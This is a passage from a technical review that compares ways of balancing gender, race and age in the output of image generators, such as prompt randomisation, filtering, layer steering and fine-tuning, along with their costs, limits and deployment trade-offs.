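The result is sensitive to which words are edited. Removing the "woman" component from either "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man. Removing it from both produced a hat with nobody wearing it, probably because the direction for "woman" also encodes "person". Li and colleagues recommend editing only the words around the main subject.

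They compared only methods that don't change the model's weights, so their study can't show whether training would do better. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved less on captions from the web than on plain prompts, which suggests that training may also help less here. Fine-tuning on prompts with clothing and objects might help, although nobody can list every combination in advance.

### Combinations and missing groups

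Balancing gender and age separately doesn't balance their combinations. Suppose half the people in a set are women and half are old. If young women make up a share t, the other shares follow:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Women | t | 0.5 − t |
| Men | 0.5 − t | t |

Suppose the targets are half women and half young people, and let t be the share of outputs that show young women. Any t from 0 to 0.5 satisfies both targets, but at t = 0.5 every woman is young and every man is old. With two genders, two ages and four races, there are 16 combinations, and 15 of their shares can vary independently. Separate targets for gender, age and race fix only five of those 15 degrees of freedom, leaving ten uncontrolled.

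A method can avoid this by treating each combination as its own group, as the coupon collector and random draws written into prompts both do. But each group is then rarer and harder to label. If a classifier is right about gender and age 95% of the time each and about race 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 77% of the time. StayFair does not yet handle combinations, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work. With four racial groups, it reduced the average drift on Stable Diffusion 3 only from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

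Unlisted attributes can also shift. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with invented patients, a filter that balanced patients by the social vulnerability of their areas also reduced the share from areas with especially high housing costs from 60% to between 35% and 41%. That change may be welcome, but the theorem doesn't control it.

Neither filtering nor steering can supply a group that the model never generates, and the coupon collector's theorem explicitly excludes this case. Training can add a missing group if developers supply pictures of it. Without new pictures, a reward for rare groups, like the one in *HoloFair*, has nothing to reinforce if the group never appears among the generated images. Shen and colleagues' method follows the classifier's gradient, so it can push an image of one group towards another, but the classifier has to recognise the missing group reliably.

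Training can also target combinations of attributes directly. Shen and colleagues' results for gender and race together are good evidence that this works for combinations the model already generates, but they don't guarantee that it works for other prompts or for untargeted combinations.

### Choosing the target

For all of these methods, users must choose a target share for each group, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The choice between equal shares and shares that match real data affects text as well as images. Women make up about 25% of the Wikipedia biographies in Vérine and colleagues' tests. A model that writes about women half the time misrepresents that collection, but matching the 25% share repeats its omissions.

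Equal gender shares conflict with workforce shares more in some occupations than in others. In the 2025 US labour statistics that Kim and colleagues cite, 52.3% of professors are women, so the two are almost the same. For mechanics, who are 98.2% male, they differ by 48 points. Context also matters, as Google found when Gemini added diversity to historical scenes that should have had none.

When a prompt mentions a pink hat, context bias control assumes that half the wearers should be men. If more women than men wear pink hats, a user may want the images to reflect that, or may have mentioned the hat without meaning to say anything about gender.

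Jiang and colleagues explicitly take no position on which target is right and leave the choice to the user. Their theorem holds for any target, so a filter can meet a target of 98% male mechanics as exactly as a target of half female mechanics.

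## What does each approach demand in deployment?

Meeting a fairness target requires access to the model, preparation and computing time. Access limits the choice of method most. Fu and colleagues describe post-hoc editing as compatible with "black-box" models, but their method, FairImagen, needs a pipeline that accepts prompt embeddings, which a text-only API doesn't accept.

### Preparation and running costs

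A method that needs no training can still be slow to run. Text Embedding Steering, by Kim and colleagues, adjusts the prompt's embedding repeatedly during 16 of the 40 denoising steps. Each time, it decodes a preview of the image, scores it with CLIP and calculates which change to the embedding would improve the score. On an RTX 4090, this raised the time per image from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds. It produced a more even gender balance than *LightFair* on the same six occupations, with a gender score of 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (about 55:45), compared with 0.30 (65:35).

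Other edits add almost no time per image. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors prepared in advance to a few of the generator's layers. On Stable Diffusion 3, this took an extra 0.056 seconds per image, compared with 3.24 seconds for FairImagen and 6.0 for Fair Diffusion. FairImagen edits the embedding only once, before sampling, so its surprisingly high figure may reflect the software more than the method.

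| Approach | Access needed | Preparation | Measured cost | If the model changes | If the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw in the prompt | Text input | List of groups | One image call | Retest | Change the odds |
| Output filter | Text input | Attribute classifier | About 3 to 5 calls per headshot | Retest the classifier | Change the target |
| FairImagen | Prompt embeddings | Labelled prompts | +3.24 s per image (Stable Diffusion 3, GPU not stated) | Refit the projection | Adjust the noise |
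| FairFlow | Layer outputs | Prompt pairs and trained vectors | +0.056 s per image (same test) | Find the layers and train again | Change the odds |
| Fair Diffusion | Noise predictions | Opposing phrases and a list of prompts | 0.118 s per step (Stable Diffusion 1.5, RTX 4090) | Retune the strength | Change the odds |
| *Balancing Act* | Bottleneck activations | Predictor trained on labels | 0.138 s per step (same test) | Train a new predictor | Change the target shares |
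| Text Embedding Steering | Embeddings and gradients | Names of the groups | 37.3 s and 9.9 GB per image, up from 3.2 s and 3.6 GB (Stable Diffusion, RTX 4090) | Retune the settings | Change the quotas |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | Weights | Classifiers and training | 0.070 s per step (Stable Diffusion 1.5, RTX 4090) | Train again | Train again |
| *LightFair* | Weights | Generated images of each group and training | 0.063 s per step (same test) | Train again | Train again |

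The times per step come from *LightFair*, which didn't time the uncorrected model. But a fine-tuned model performs almost the same calculations as the original, so the last two rows give a reasonable baseline. Compared with that baseline, *Balancing Act* roughly doubles generation time.

Training uses less processor time in the long run only if the deployer makes enough images. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning took 384 processor-hours. Text Embedding Steering adds 34 seconds per image, so it would use as much time after about 40,000 images, ignoring the difference between the processors. FairFlow would reach that total after about 25 million images. Text Embedding Steering therefore suits a set of illustrations better than a busy service.

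Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is impractical because every new target needs its own version of the model. The main burden is training and testing each version. Storage is a smaller problem, since the LoRA that *LightFair* trains for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 3.7 million parameters, which fit in about 7 MB at two bytes each. Separate corrections can sometimes work together without more training. Loading *LightFair*'s gender and race corrections at once reduced the bias score for six combined groups from 0.29 to 0.14, on a scale with a maximum of 0.33.

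### When each request is for one image

Batch-level methods need several images of the same subject at once, but many requests are for a single image. If *Balancing Act* runs on a batch of one, the batch average is that face's probability of being female. A 50:50 target then pushes the face towards looking androgynous.

Pooling requests from different users doesn't solve this, because female nurses and male firefighters would offset each other in the overall gender balance. The service would have to hold each request until others for the same occupation arrived.

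Text Embedding Steering is easier to adapt. It makes quick previews of a batch, ranks them by how male or female they look, assigns half to each group, and then optimises each image separately. A service could replace the ranking with a random draw for each request, although some images would then need a larger change.

Random draws balance the images across many requests but not within one. If a user asks for four portraits and the program draws each gender independently, all four people have the same gender one time in eight, and the split is even only three times in eight. It's better to shuffle a list of two women and two men and assign one to each portrait. Each portrait still has an equal chance of showing a woman or a man, so the long-run shares don't change.

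### Moving to another architecture

Many internal edits depend on the U-Net's bottleneck or, like Lee and Kim's, on its cross-attention layers. Even moving to a larger U-Net can require more training. *RespoDiff* (2025), a bottleneck method, retrained its components for SDXL.

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers with joint attention, in which words and image patches influence each other within the same layers. They have no U-Net bottleneck and no separate cross-attention layers to edit. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for suitable layers:

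1. They ran two prompts from the same starting noise. The prompts named the same occupation but different demographic groups.
2. They copied one layer's image activations from the second run into the first during the early steps.
3. They measured how closely the result resembled the second image, and repeated this for every layer.

The most influential layers were numbers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. For each of these layers, Chen and colleagues trained a steering vector by minimising

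L = L_hub + 0.2 · L_out + 0.01 · L_reg

L_hub is the distance between the steered activations and those for a prompt that names the desired group. L_out is the same distance for the network's final prediction, and L_reg keeps the vectors small. During the first 30% of sampling, the program adds the vectors to the activations and rescales the result to the activations' original length.

On a scale where 1 is perfect balance, the gender score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.113 to 0.597 on Stable Diffusion 3. Both final scores correspond to a 30:70 split. The true balance may be better, because Chen and colleagues generated only six images per prompt. If they scored each prompt separately, even an unbiased generator would average about 0.69 with so few images.

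Choosing the layers carefully helped, but random layers still reached 0.430 on Stable Diffusion 3, so the other layers also influence gender. Training the vectors mattered more. Vectors calculated by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's scored 0.090, slightly worse than no intervention. A method like EquiSteer, which calculates its vectors from contrasting prompts, may therefore not transfer to a joint-attention model. EquiSteer did work on SANA, but that transformer keeps separate cross-attention layers.

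A method that runs on a new architecture may still reduce bias very little. FairImagen scored 0.560 for gender on Stable Diffusion 3 in its developers' test but only 0.173 in Chen and colleagues' test. *LightFair* reduced the gender score of a transformer-based Stable Diffusion only from 0.33 to 0.29, where 0 is perfect balance. HoloFair provides better evidence that fine-tuning works on transformers, because its reinforcement learning improved the overall fairness of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

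Few-step models are distilled versions of larger generators, trained to produce an image in a few steps. *BiasIG* (2026) found that three distilled versions of SDXL (SDXL-Lightning, LCM-SDXL and SDXL-Turbo) were more biased than SDXL itself. Steering also has fewer steps in which to act, since the first 30% of sampling in a four-step model is about one step. Prompt rewriting avoids this problem, and in *KG-FairDiff* it reduced the combined imbalance of race, gender and age on SD Lightning.

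Other generators build an image token by token, much as a language model writes text. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) found race and gender bias in such systems and, in one of them, VILA-U, traced it mostly to the language model. Methods that adjust noise predictions can't work in these generators. The activation steering used on language models might work, but a deployer would have to test it. Prompts and filters can still be used because they don't depend on the architecture.

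### Removing or losing a correction

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the random draw, the filter or the steering vectors. Fine-tuning puts the correction into the weights, so it also reaches users who don't know about it, provided the developer merges any separate LoRA file into the model. Fine-tuning works best before the first release, because otherwise users can keep downloading the uncorrected version.

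Some fine-tuned corrections still depend on code outside the model. *LightFair* switches text encoders during denoising, so a developer has to distribute both encoders and the code that switches between them.

If a developer built FairFlow's steering vector for "female" into the weights, as a constant in the relevant layer, every image would receive the same push towards "female". The random choice between groups would still have to happen outside the model.

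Later training can also erode a correction. If a user fine-tunes a balanced model on photographs of engineers who are nearly all men, ordinary training rewards the model for matching those photographs and does nothing to preserve the earlier balance. It is unclear how much training would undo the correction. *LightFair* tests its correction on new prompts and in combination with other fairness methods, but not after further ordinary training.

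The closest evidence comes from *BiasIG*, which found that distilled models were more biased than the original, SDXL. Distillation is a form of later training, so a deliberate correction could plausibly weaken in the same way. But SDXL had no such correction, so the finding doesn't show how quickly one would disappear.

### Three deployments

A company that uses a closed API should choose attributes such as gender and race at random and add them to the prompt when the user hasn't specified them and the setting allows a choice. Nizam and Davis show how to do this through any text interface with a declared target, which the company can later compare with the results. The company should draw gender and race together, because specifying one can skew the other. On SDXL-Turbo, *BiasIG* found that adding "South Asian" to "tennis player" made the images heavily male.

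The company can then label each image and repeat the prompt if the label doesn't match the draw. With no limit on retries, the labels follow the target exactly, as long as every prompt sometimes succeeds. This takes few extra calls when the generator usually produces what the prompt requests. With HiDream's 97.4% success rate for headshots, the average would be about 1.03 calls per image if all groups were equally easy to generate. For HiDream's group photos, which matched the request only 21.9% of the time, the average would be at least 4.6. The company should also have people check a sample of the labels from time to time, since the provider can change the model without warning.

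A service that hosts an open-weight model has more choices, but the best place to start is still to draw a group at random and name it in the prompt. This needs no training, and naming the group gave fairer results than any of the internal edits in Fu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3. If the prompts often fail or change unrelated details, the service could try layer steering like FairFlow's, with a new draw for each image. Steering adds negligible time, and the target can differ between requests. The service should test steering on its own prompts and guidance settings, because a 30:70 split may not be good enough.

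Fine-tuning makes more sense for a service whose target is stable and whose prompts resemble the training prompts. It also removes the need to name a group in every prompt. Text Embedding Steering is probably too slow for such a service, since it would need almost 12 times as much processor time to generate the same number of images.

A developer releasing weights should fine-tune, because downstream users may discard any correction outside the weights. Shen and colleagues' method fits this case better than *LightFair*, although it scored lower in *LightFair*'s own test, because it works with an ordinary sampler. The developer should measure the balance again after any distillation and publish the target, so users know what the correction was meant to achieve.

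Combining fine-tuning with a post-hoc method is useful when each fixes a different problem. Shen and colleagues' training for gender and race moved the average gender split from about 83:17 to 58:42. For a subject with those splits, filtering a large batch to exactly 50:50 would take about 2.9 calls per image kept before training and 1.2 after it. Classifier errors would also have less effect after training. Adding StayFair is also useful because it roughly halved the fine-tuned model's drift across guidance scales.

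Combining two methods that fix the same problem may add little. *LightFair* had a gender score of 0.30 alone and 0.23 when combined with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Settings that suited the original model may also overcorrect a fine-tuned one, so a deployer who adds a post-hoc method after fine-tuning should choose the method's strength by measuring the fine-tuned model.
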